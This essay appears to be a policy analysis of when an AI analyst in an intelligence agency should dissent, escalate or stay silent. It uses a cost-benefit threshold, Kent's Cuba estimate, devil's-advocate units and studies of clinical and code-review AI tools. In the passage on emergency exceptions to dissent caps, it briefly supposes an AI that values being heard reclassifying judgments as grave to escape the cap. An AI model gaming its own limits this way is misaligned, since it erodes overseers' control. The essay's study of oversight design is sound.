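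A serious weakness of the rule is that the threshold approaches zero as *G* grows. If *G* is 1,000, the AI should dissent at 4 percent. If *G* is a million, which some people would consider low for a nuclear war, the AI should dissent at 0.004 percent, or one chance in 25,000. Almost any judgment about a nuclear power carries a risk that large. Checking whether the AI's estimate of such a risk was accurate would also take tens of thousands of resolved forecasts.

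Even much larger probabilities can cause problems. Suppose the AI finds 400 judgments that each carry a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe with *G* = 1,000. Taken alone, each dissent has an expected benefit of 0.3 × (50 − 19) = 9.3 units and uses 6 units of attention, so it seems worthwhile. But about 380 of the 400 will be false alarms. If they wear readers down until *h* falls to 0.1, the expected benefit of each dissent drops to 3.1 units, less than the 6 units of attention it uses. Readers will also be less likely to act on the AI's ordinary dissents.

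Small errors in the probability also matter. If the AI puts the chance at 5 percent when it is really 1 percent, a reader who acts on the dissent loses 9.8 units on average instead of gaining 31.

Sherman Kent's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) describes the same danger in human analysis. Analysts are tempted to write a "worst case" estimate, which lists everything terrible that an adversary could do, because nobody can then accuse them of having missed anything. Kent expected readers either to tire of "the cry of wolf" or to take fright and adopt a drastically wrong policy. In the rule's terms, he worried about a falling *h* and a large *W*.

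### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

Kent was defending his office's most famous mistake, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). In that estimate, the agencies acknowledged that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. But they added that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would require a far greater willingness to take risks than the Soviets had shown so far.

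Kent thought this was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Soviet leaders had been cautious throughout the Cold War, and there was no direct sign of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later found that eight of more than a thousand reports could be related to the weapons. Kent agreed that two or three of them should have made the analysts hesitate, but none had arrived by September 19.

Abbot Smith thought the drafters probably wanted to say that the Soviets were unlikely to send missiles, but that the risk was still great enough for the government to prepare for them. Readers took in only the first point. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that the intelligence board had concluded "without reservation" that Cuba would not become a strategic base, although Smith found the text labored and full of doubt.

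An AI could have agreed with the agencies about the probability and still had good reason to dissent. Suppose it put the chance of missiles at 10 percent, above the 4 percent threshold for *G* = 1,000 and *W* = 20. The dissent might have read, "We agree that missiles are unlikely, at about one chance in ten, but the danger is great enough that the government should look for them now." The AI would be disputing the implied judgment that the reader can safely do nothing more, so *p* is the chance that the missiles are there.

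John McCone, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, made almost this argument. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he was on his honeymoon in France when he learned that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. He cabled that such costly defenses were hard to explain unless they were there to hide something, such as ballistic missiles. In another cable, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), he wrote that he did not want to be "overly alarming" but that the agencies "must keep government informed of danger of a surprise."

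McCone's CIA staff replied, in the State Department's *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, that missiles were unlikely because of the risk of American intervention, and that top officials already realized some developments might escape detection once the air defenses were working. In effect, they argued that *G* was small because the readers already knew. Kennedy's recollection suggests that at least one important reader had not absorbed this.

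McCone objected again on September 20, the day after the estimate came out. An internal memorandum in the CIA's document collection *Prelude to Crisis* records that this changed nothing because the agencies had already endorsed and released the estimate. The memorandum also cites no evidence that McCone's first cable had left the CIA, presumably because he had already given his view to several cabinet members and White House officials in August. Policymakers had therefore heard the objection, but it never appeared alongside the estimate's judgment.

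The case also shows how much the threshold depends on what the reader would do. According to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the United States discovered the missiles only because McCone pressed for reconnaissance flights over the island against his analysts' advice. The flights carried some risk. One American U-2 spy plane had just strayed over the Soviet Far East, and another was lost over China on September 8. But an unnecessary flight would do far less harm than an unnecessary air strike. Raising *W* from 20 to 500 raises the threshold from 4 to 35 percent. A 10 percent chance of missiles could therefore justify a dissent recommending photographs, but not one recommending an attack, so a dissent about risk should include the recommended response.

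Michael Douglas Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007) quotes a scholarly study that found "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's dissent. This is fair if the question is how to predict Soviet behavior, since one correct hunch proves little. But the case for a dissent about risk doesn't depend on the missiles being there. If the chance of missiles was 10 percent, the flights could have been worth making even if nine in ten such warnings turned up no missiles. Michael Smith also reports that since at least the mid-1990s policymakers have increasingly asked about "high impact, low probability" outcomes.

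Agencies would have to score these dissents differently from ordinary ones, by checking their calibration. If the AI issues 50 such dissents, each with a 10 percent probability, about five should come true. Abbot Smith suspected that even a clearly worded version of the Cuba warning would have counted as a wrong estimate, because senior readers pay little attention to qualifications.

### Keeping remote dangers from crowding out the rest

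The simplest remedy is a minimum probability for dissent. A 10 percent minimum would eliminate the 400 dissents at 5 percent. It would also rule out dissent over a 5 percent chance of something ten times as bad, even though the rule gives that dissent a net value of about 138 units. The best argument for a minimum is that an AI's smallest probabilities are the hardest to verify, so much of this value may be imaginary. Managers could set the minimum at the lowest probability at which they have tested the AI's calibration.

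A minimum probability for dissent might have blocked a warning about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kent wrote that the agencies' estimate had judged their deployment "highly unlikely." The nearest terms on today's official scale cover 5 to 20 percent, so an AI that roughly agreed with the agencies could have put the probability above or below a 10 percent minimum.

Managers could instead require the AI to cite a specific fact that is more likely if the danger is real, so that it can't dissent merely because coups and wars are always possible. For example, suppose an attack has a 2 percent chance to begin with. If the AI finds a troop movement that is three times as likely before an attack as otherwise, the chance rises to about 6 percent, which is above the 4 percent threshold.

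Kent's board applied a strict version of this test when it considered reopening an estimate. The subject had to have considerable current importance, and the new evidence had to be firm and point to a significant change. The board would not normally reopen an estimate to turn a "probably" into an "almost certainly." This kept the work manageable, but because the case had to meet every condition, even the gravest danger could not make up for weak evidence. Kent maintained that the reports that predated the October 14 photographs should at most have softened the wording on Cuba.

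An adversary who is hiding something will try to leave no firm evidence, and McCone had warned that the air defenses might make the preparations impossible to detect. A good test would therefore accept a fact that is hard to explain if nothing is being hidden, as well as a direct sighting. The anti-aircraft sites would have qualified if they were harder to explain without missiles than with them. McCone thought they were and Kent's board did not, so the test would have focused their argument on that useful question without settling it.

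The third remedy is a single standing warning. The AI lists remote dangers and their probabilities in one document, and individual papers refer to it in one line, as with the Russia and China assumption. This keeps the AI from counting the same catastrophe again in every paper that touches on it, since the *G* of a repeated dissent is close to zero.

Readers can start to ignore a standing warning, as they did Kent's repetitive post-mortems. To prevent this, the AI could alert them when a listed danger has, say, doubled in probability.

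These remedies work best together. Remote dangers should go into the standing warning by default, and the AI should dissent from a particular judgment when it can cite a specific fact that makes the danger more likely in that case. The AI then needs a minimum probability only to exclude estimates too small for anyone to test. Under this arrangement, the AI could have dissented on Cuba because of the anti-aircraft sites, but it would not have attached the same warning to every paper about the Soviet Union.

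### Choosing disagreements by what they would change

Research on a similar problem suggests that when more disagreements pass the threshold than people can examine, starting with the largest can be a mistake.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied how to divide the reviewing of scientific papers between an AI and people. The AI rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a human reviewer was then consulted on only a few of them. The researchers wanted to choose the aspects that would best predict the average score the paper had received from its reviewers. They ranked each aspect by

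*β*² × *V*,

where *V* is how much the human opinion varies in ways that the AI's rating doesn't predict, and *β* is how strongly that unpredicted part bears on the final score.

In a test on 3,408 papers from a machine learning conference, predictions based on the AI's ratings plus human views on three aspects were about as accurate as those based on human views on all ten. The typical error was 0.475 points with one of the AI models, compared with 0.481 for the full human review. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the humans would probably disagree most gave clearly worse results.

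The size of the gap between an AI analyst's estimate and the agencies' can be misleading because some gaps are constant. If the AI always puts the chance of a coup 15 percentage points higher than the agencies do, they could predict its estimate by adding 15 to their own, so they learn nothing new about any particular country from the disagreement. A smaller disagreement deserves attention first if the AI usually agrees with the agencies on the subject and the reader's decision depends on the answer.

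The method never selected ethics, because only 1.6 to 3.8 percent of the reviews mentioned it. Similarly, a ranking based on past intelligence disputes might never select a nuclear attack or a new pandemic. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which subjects people must always examine. In their tests, this added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy.

The evidence is limited because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract human opinions from old reviews instead of asking reviewers directly. They also tested how well the method reproduced past scores, not whether it improved decisions. But when the method could choose three aspects, it selected the same ones for every paper: strength of evidence, originality and significance. If intelligence disputes are similar, managers may be able to write a short fixed list of the kinds of disagreement to examine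 first, without building a system that decides case by case.

### Using the rule when nobody can price the stakes

A uniform threshold implies an estimate of the stakes, even if nobody can say whether a coup is worth 100 units or 300. With the earlier values, a uniform threshold of 60 percent is correct only if *G* is about 47 for every judgment, which treats a bad harvest and a surprise attack as equally serious.

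Managers can use coarse classes instead, then check how much the thresholds depend on the numbers. This table shows the thresholds if the true stakes are half or twice what they assumed.

| Class | Assumed *G* | Threshold if *G* is half as large | As assumed | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30 | never worth dissenting | 80% | 50% |
| Serious | 100 | 57% | 33% | 18% |
| Grave | 1,000 | 8% | 4% | 2% |

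In the serious class, the AI should dissent at 70 percent confidence and stay silent at 10 percent, whichever figure is right. The exact stakes affect the decision only when confidence is between 18 and 57 percent. An agency could apply the rule to a few hundred past disagreements, with *G* halved and then doubled, and count how many decisions change. If few do, the agency doesn't need to settle the exact figures.

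Errors in the other quantities matter less in this class. Halving or doubling *c* moves the threshold to 25 or 50 percent, and halving or doubling *W* moves it to 27 or 43 percent.

Putting a judgment in the wrong class is a bigger risk. Moving it from serious to grave cuts the threshold from 33 to 4 percent, a much larger change than any in the serious row. Managers should therefore define the classes by recognizable consequences that an error could have, such as war, and have two people separately classify the same sample of judgments. If the two often disagree about which judgments are grave, managers should revise the definitions before the AI uses them.

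## Handling disagreements that fall short of formal dissent

Most of an AI analyst's disagreements will fall below the threshold for formal dissent, but many could still help the person writing the draft. Suppose the threshold for a judgment about a coup is 33 percent, and the AI thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its dissenting view is right. A senior official shouldn't have to read about that disagreement, but the drafter probably should, since checking it takes only a few minutes and nothing else is lost if the AI is wrong.

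### From private comment to formal dissent

One workable arrangement has four levels, which borrow from the way agencies already coordinate estimates.

| Level | Who sees it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Private comment | The drafter | The drafter changes the text or ignores the comment |
| Question requiring an answer | The drafter and an editor | The drafter answers in writing before the draft goes to other agencies |
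| Reservation | Everyone coordinating the draft | The group settles it, the AI drops it, or it goes to the board |
| Formal dissent | The senior reader | The dissent appears next to the judgment |

Suppose a draft says that country A's army will probably stay loyal because the government has paid the soldiers' overdue wages. The AI notices that the only source for the payment is the finance ministry, so it leaves a private comment suggesting the wording "the government says it has paid." It then finds that a key judgment, that the president will survive the year, depends on the payment, and asks the drafter for other evidence that the soldiers were paid. If the drafter cites reports from two garrisons, the AI doesn't pursue the matter further. If the drafter doesn't answer, the AI enters a reservation.

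The analyst should escalate an objection when it bears on a central judgment and the drafter either misses the deadline for answering or gives an answer that leaves the dissent probability above the threshold. Important new evidence can justify escalating immediately. Repetition should not be a reason to escalate, because an AI can repeat an objection without effort.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank machine interventions on a similar scale, from displaying information through highlighting, recommending and interrupting to a "hard stop" that blocks a person's work and, finally, a takeover by the machine. They advise designers to choose the least assertive level that works, because a misleading interruption does more damage when it is forceful. They drew this advice from 120 articles and revised it after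 feedback from 21 practitioners, but say it still needs testing in practice. On their scale, a question requiring an answer is an interruption, but it would become a hard stop if nobody could waive it. The editor should therefore be able to waive it.

When a crisis leaves no time to exchange written questions and answers, the AI should skip the lower levels of disagreement and enter a reservation on any central judgment it seriously doubts. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, for example, the translation of a threatening Soviet note to Britain and France reached Kent's office at about nine in the evening. Abbot Smith drafted an estimate in roughly half an hour, and the agencies' intelligence chiefs approved it around midnight.

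### One premise, one dissent

In the example, the premise that the soldiers were paid might also support judgments that the election will go ahead and that the opposition will find no allies among the soldiers. An AI that checked each judgment separately would object three times. Instead, it can check which objections would disappear if the soldiers had in fact been paid, and combine those into a single item that names the premise and lists the judgments that depend on it.

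Several small objections can also add up to a serious one when merged. With the values used earlier, a moderate judgment with *G* = 30 has a threshold of 80 percent. If three such judgments would all fail because of one false premise, the merged item has *G* = 90 and a threshold of 36 percent, or 53 percent if the harm from acting on a mistaken dissent also triples. An AI that was 60 percent sure the premise was false would not dissent on any of the three judgments alone, but should dissent on the premise.

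The AI shouldn't merge objections just because they share a subject. If it merged an objection about soldiers' wages with one about a general's quarrel with the president, a good answer about the wages would close both, and nobody would look into the quarrel.

### How Kent's chairmen sorted objections

Kent's office dealt with human objections in a similar way. A member of his board chaired each coordination meeting, where representatives of the other agencies argued for changes to the draft. Kent put their disagreements into three classes. The first was minor differences, which the group often settled by changing the text. In the second, the representative was speaking for someone else in his agency, such as a political desk at the State Department, and felt obliged to make a serious effort whether or not he agreed. When the chairman thought the discussion had gone on long enough, he ended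 it and offered the representative the right to dissent. The third was serious conflicts, which might start as reservations but were bound to become dissents when the intelligence chiefs met.

If a manager tells an AI analyst to defend the agency's position, it will do so tirelessly, and other agencies may mistake its arguments for an independent view. The record should name the manager who gave the instruction.

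Kent thought an outsider would have settled some disputes by flipping a coin. In one case, the board was asked how an important developing country would behave in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board tried to avoid the question, then wrote that the country almost certainly would not side with the Soviets voluntarily. One intelligence chief dissented, with no more evidence than the board had. An AI could generate any number of disputes like this, because it can put a probability on anything. When neither side can cite a fact that favors its view, the AI should suggest lower analytic confidence in a private comment and take the disagreement no further.

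When an argument dragged on, the chairman quickly weighed how important the point was, how firmly the representative was holding to it, and whether a defeated representative would get his chief to take it to the board and then dissent. He preferred to settle minor points on the spot, partly to save the chiefs' time. He would not compromise on a point that mattered to the sense of the paper, and he urged the representative to put the dissent in writing so the meeting could move on.

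An AI's persistence is little evidence that its objection is sound, because an AI can defend a weak point indefinitely or give up a strong one when first challenged. The chairman of an AI channel could instead check how much the dissent probability changes after the AI reads the drafter's best answer. A fall from 70 percent to 65 suggests that the answer didn't deal with the objection, while a fall to 20 means that the AI should drop the objection.

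The best representatives brought sheets with the sentence they disliked crossed out and their proposed replacement beside it. The most difficult ones said that a paragraph made them uncomfortable, couldn't explain why, and refused to dissent. An AI can easily follow the best representatives' example by attaching a replacement sentence to every objection.

Kojm's consultations usually left the board with only one or two contested points, a method he had learned as a congressional staff member preparing committee meetings. He insisted that it didn't mean watering down judgments. The board still had a real discussion almost every time, and it could resolve the points because there were so few. He wouldn't schedule an estimate that had too many open questions. The same rule would suit an AI channel. If five separate AI reservations remain after coordination, either the draft or the AI probably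 needs more work, and sending the reader five dissents wouldn't fix the problem.

### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

The most relevant test of graded AI objections comes from medicine. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads a clinician's notes during the visit and looks for mistakes. A green check mark means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change anything.

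*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda tuned these levels, mostly by putting examples of each color in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs always triggered red. At first, gaps in the patient's medical history did too. Those alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed that rule. The first version had only red alerts. Penda added yellow because many useful corrections were moderately important, and green because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. A drafter would probably also like to know when the AI has finished reading and has nothing to add.

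Penda also had to get the timing right. It considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs as soon as the clinician finishes a section of the notes. An AI analyst should likewise comment before a drafter has defended a judgment in front of colleagues. It could comment as early as the terms of reference, which the National Intelligence Council's members already review before drafting begins.

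Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

The red alerts did little until managers followed them up. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician had the tool. For clinicians without it, the software recorded the alerts but didn't display them. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest. The share of visits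 in which the first check produced a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

These results have weaknesses. OpenAI made the model, paid for the study and helped analyze it. Clinicians could also clear some red alerts by writing fuller notes without treating the patient differently, and the physicians judged quality from those same notes. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

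In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomized trial of an AI decision support tool, run with 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but not by a statistically significant amount. Expert reviewers did, however, give higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool.

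The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts considered the clinicians' choice about whether to follow the advice unjustified 72 percent of the time. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, the trial's organizers did nothing extra to encourage clinicians to respond. People can respond poorly even to mandatory alerts that are nearly always sound, so in an intelligence agency someone other than the drafter should check the answers to the AI's most important questions.

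### What software reviewers do with automated comments

Software companies have extensive experience with low-level objections. Before developers add a change to shared code, colleagues review it and comment on particular lines. At Google, the Tricorder platform adds automated warnings to these comments. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was technically correct. Developers can also click a button to mark a warning as not useful, and Google tries to keep the rate of these clicks below 10 percent.

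A check that performs badly can be switched off. According to *Tricorder*, that threat and pride in their work strongly motivate the people who write the checks to fix them. Often only the wording of a warning needs fixing.

An agency could manage private comments this way. If drafters nearly always ignore the AI's remarks about undated reports, managers can reword those remarks and, if that doesn't help, stop them. The rule would be dangerous at higher levels, because an analyst who dismisses a sound objection may not learn for years that it was sound. Drafters also have a personal interest in judgments they have written. If their dismissals could switch off a category of serious objection, the objections they found hardest to answer might be the first to disappear.

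Language models now write many code review comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI tools on open-source projects. People marked 73 percent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67 percent of Cursor's and 55 percent of Codex's. The best predictor of success was a suggested replacement that the developer could apply directly, which fits Kent's preference for representatives who brought their own text. Long and complex comments did worse.

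The researchers also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112, developers explained that they had written the code that way on purpose, often for reasons the AI couldn't see. In 67, the AI was wrong. In 114, developers had accepted the comment but not updated its status. An AI analyst would often face the first problem, because agencies sometimes negotiate an odd phrase for reasons that don't appear in the draft. A short note from the drafter explaining the phrase would keep the AI from raising it again.

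More AI comments may not reduce reviewers' work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes. Developers rated giving reviewers more support and having authors deal with problems before submitting their work among the most helpful strategies. In an agency, the drafter could go through the AI's private comments before any other analyst sees the draft.

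### What AI developers tell their models

Published guidelines from AI developers favor the lower levels. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should express disagreement by raising concerns in the conversation, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorization or declining to take part, not through deception or sabotage. They may also report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to approve this has done so. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec compare the model to a conscientious employee who politely pushes back but respects the user's final decision.

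A model that follows this advice will tend to object once and then defer to the drafter. That works for a private comment, but it could also keep a serious objection from going any further. The agency therefore has to tell the model explicitly that it may escalate an unresolved objection, and how to do so.

### How serious objections get buried

A drafter under pressure has a strong reason to keep an objection at the lowest level, where nobody else will see it. The AI may also assign one to that level by mistake. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who thought an infant had a cold. A yellow alert, which she was free to ignore, prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. She said that on any other day she would have missed the problem.

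Penda's colors were only a rough guide to errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of the visits that ended on red for treatment, 54 percent of those that ended on yellow and 34 percent of those that ended on green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about the same for all three colors. The physicians often disagreed with one another, which makes the comparison less reliable, but an agency that looked only at the top level would still miss many errors.

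Most objections at the lowest level may never get a reply. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues found, people had replied to only 1,056, or 7 percent. Even a "resolved" comment may have had little effect, because the label means only that somebody closed the discussion. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that valid comments by human reviewers led to code changes 60 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 to 19.2 percent for valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. The two studies covered different tools, so the gap between their figures doesn't show how many resolved comments had no effect.

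A problem can also return after someone fixes it. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, simulated this with small programs that went through several revisions. A rule that marked a comment as settled once the line it referred to had changed was wrong in 73 percent of the versions where the problem remained. A rule that stopped checking after the first successful fix caught none of the problems that came back. Rechecking whenever related code changed caught 80 to 88 percent of them. The same practice carries over easily to real documents, though they are messier than these programs. If the drafter settles the objection about wages by citing two garrison reports, the AI should recheck the objection when someone deletes one of them.

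Drafters can also get around an objection by making the text vaguer. Kent admitted that some crisp statements almost inevitably became vaguer during coordination to satisfy potential dissenters. An AI that raises dozens of objections could make this much worse, because the quickest way to end its objections would be to replace "will probably" with "may." The AI should treat an objection as settled only if the drafter has supplied evidence, corrected the judgment or openly stated the uncertainty.

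Automatically promoting every unanswered question to the board could overwhelm it, though that would be the safest approach. Kent thought his system could handle about 50 full estimates a year. If an AI asked four questions about each and drafters left a quarter of them unanswered, automatic promotion would add 50 reservations a year, or one per estimate. If one in five of those concerned a key judgment, promoting only those would cut the number to ten. The other 40 could stay where they are, as long as the drafter can't delete them and another analyst regularly reads a sample.

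Kent's system had two further protections that an agency could copy. First, a representative who lost an argument could appeal to his chief, who could raise it at the board. An AI has no such chief, so the agency would have to name someone outside the drafting team to hear its appeals. Second, Kent's office sent the director a memo before meetings, listing the disputes it hadn't managed to settle. This practice began in the early 1950s, after Kent heard that an Army intelligence officer was about to go back on an agreed position and left a rude handwritten warning at the director's place at the table, which the director read aloud to the meeting. A similar one-page list of the AI's open objections to key judgments would let the chairman of the board spot a buried objection without having to read them all.

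## Caps, required minimums and who controls the threshold

A dissent cap sets a maximum number of formal dissents for each paper or period, which protects the reader's time and makes the AI choose its strongest objections. A threshold alone doesn't limit the number, so a reader could receive none for months and then ten in a week.

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, built an AI critic that raised four objections at a time to design students' plans for a city website where residents report problems like potholes. Han and Martelaro chose four after pilot tests, to balance a range of views against what a student could take in. They didn't try other numbers in the main experiment. The critic produced four objections whether or not a plan deserved them, so the number was a minimum as well as a cap.

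### Six disagreements in one week

Suppose the cap is four dissents a quarter. In the third week, country A moves troops toward country B, and the AI finds six disagreements that all pass their thresholds. The last column gives the expected value of each dissent under the earlier rule, *h*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*W*] − *c*, with *h* = 0.3, *W* = 20 and *c* = 6.

| Agreed judgment that the AI disputes | *G* | Dissent probability | Value of dissenting |
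|---|---|---|---|
| A will not attack B | 1,000 | 20% | 49.2 |
| B's neighbor would stay out of a war | 1,000 | 10% | 18.6 |
| B's government would survive an attack | 100 | 65% | 11.4 |
| A cannot call up its reserves before spring | 100 | 50% | 6.0 |
| A's main supplier would cut off its arms | 100 | 45% | 4.2 |
| Trade talks between A and B will resume | 30 | 90% | 1.5 |

All six dissents are worth 90.9 units and the best four are worth 85.2, so the cap loses only 6 percent of the value. If the two extra dissents made readers slightly less likely to act on any of them, so that *h* fell from 30 to 28 percent, all six would be worth 82.4 units, less than the best four under the cap.

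But this assumes the AI has all six in front of it when it chooses. If they arrived one at a time, in reverse order, and the AI sent each as it came, the trade talks and three others would use up the cap. Those four are worth 23.1 units, and the reader would hear nothing about the attack or the neighbor. If the AI had already dissented three times that quarter, it could send only one of the six.

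A cap of four would seldom matter if qualifying disagreements arrived independently. At an average of two a quarter, more than four would occur in only about one quarter in 19. But serious errors cluster, because a crisis tests many judgments at once and those judgments often share a premise. On October 4, 1973, the US agencies' joint warning report called a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely in the immediate future. On October 6, the day Egypt and Syria attacked, the CIA's daily bulletin said an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria. An estimate issued that day said heavy fighting would almost certainly last no more than a week, but the war lasted nearly three weeks.

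An AI that disputed these four judgments separately would have used up a quarter's dissents in its first week. Three of the judgments assumed that neither government saw anything to gain from attacking, so merging objections that share a premise would have left two dissents, one on that premise and one on the length of the war.

Managers can also replace the cap by raising *c*, the value of the attention a dissent takes up, after each dissent in a quarter. If *c* goes up by 5 units each time, it rises from 6 to 16 after two dissents. The threshold then goes from 4 to 7 percent for a grave judgment and from 33 to 61 percent for a serious one, while moderate ones are no longer worth raising. If the AI saw all six disagreements at once, it would send the first three in the table and hold back the rest. If they arrived one at a time in reverse order, it would send all of them except the one about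 the arms supplier. The reader would then get more minor dissents but would still hear about the attack and the neighbor.

### Emergency exceptions

An agency that prefers a fixed cap can exempt grave judgments from it. In the example, the dissents about the attack and the neighbor would not count toward the cap, and the other four would just fit within it.

The exemption creates an incentive to classify more judgments as grave. Reclassifying a judgment from serious to grave already cuts its threshold from 33 to 4 percent, and it would also exempt the dissent from the cap. A team that wants its AI to look useful, or an AI that has learned to value being heard, could keep reclassifying borderline judgments as grave until the cap no longer applied to any important ones.

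An exception can also fail because nobody invokes it. If the office that wrote the judgment has to declare an emergency first, it will do so only once it believes there is one, and that may be the point in dispute. In the first days of October 1973, agencies that considered war unlikely had no reason to declare an emergency.

The AI should therefore be able to invoke the exception itself, as long as it cites a specific fact that makes the danger more likely. Someone outside the drafting office can review each use afterward, judging it by the evidence available at the time rather than by whether the danger came true. If the reviewers reject most uses, managers should rewrite the definition of "grave." Limiting the number of exceptions would bring back the problem the exception was meant to solve. Borrowing dissents from the next quarter has a similar flaw, because a second crisis may come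 before the AI has made up for the borrowed dissents.

### Requiring dissent

The opposite of a cap is a required minimum, such as one AI dissent in every estimate. A minimum has some appeal because an AI that hasn't dissented for a year might be sycophantic, badly tuned or deliberately muted, and a minimum would keep the dissent channel in use.

If an estimate contains 20 judgments and 1 percent of judgments are seriously wrong, only about 18 percent of estimates contain a serious error (1 − 0.99²⁰). An AI required to dissent once per estimate would raise a false alarm in the other 82 percent, even if it always picked out the worst judgment. Its precision would be about 18 percent. In the earlier example, dissents from serious judgments broke even at 33 percent, so these would do more harm than good.

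After the 1973 war, American intelligence officials considered a standing duty to object. William Colby had led the CIA and the wider intelligence community for only a month when the war began. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that "somehow" they had to build an automatic challenge to the consensus into the analytical process. He told his staff to develop regular systems for this, including devil's advocates assigned to argue against the prevailing view.

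In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who led the effort, had an officer play the part at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had counted three trials, including one on a paper about Soviet détente policy. Graham also suggested adding an artificial dissent, labeled as such and printed as an annex, to estimates that "passed unanimously year after year."

Most managers the staff interviewed opposed a permanent arrangement, and said that many papers had deadlines too tight for one. They preferred to deal with disagreement early, among the analysts. Some thought a devil's advocate drifts toward extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong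 but that it is rash to assume they always are.

In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, proposed as a compromise that an experienced officer argue the other side only when a paper was unusually significant, was clearly controversial, or could do great damage if wrong. No known record shows that Colby decided on it. The idea came back in 1977 and again in 1982, when a review panel recommended trying it on one or two subjects. The CIA set up a small contrarian unit, the Red Cell, within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks. The original order for a regular system had produced three recorded trials in its first year and then a proposal that nobody adopted, largely because the system depended on the managers whose work it would have challenged.

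Israel's military intelligence service created a permanent department, known as Ipcha Mistabra, to challenge its assessments. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* attributes its creation to the shock of the 1973 war. The head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before October 7, 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went in writing to all the senior military and political decision-makers. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) concluded that senior officials ignored analysts' warnings before the attack.

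The unit therefore had a mandate, access and, in this case, the right answer, but officials still ignored its four warnings. They would have had a better excuse if many of its earlier warnings had been false alarms, so it would help to know how many were.

The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, describes it in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*. He leads a small team with full access to information and reports directly to the service's director. In its early years the team reviewed dozens of finished products each year and discussed its findings with the analysts. Claver warns of "contrarian fatigue" and says the aim is to test an assessment's logic, not to prove it wrong. Relations became tense when the team began to assess the organization as well, because some departments saw this as management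 oversight. Support from senior leaders kept the office going.

Claver is describing his own office, so his account is probably favorable, but the Dutch arrangement avoids the main fault of a quota. The team has to examine a product but is free to find nothing wrong with it. An AI can examine every judgment. An agency worried that its AI is failing to dissent can require a short record of which judgments it checked and how close the nearest one came to the threshold, without setting a number of dissents.

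### Sincere and assigned objections

Psychologists have tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favored a low award. In some groups a third person argued for a high one, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

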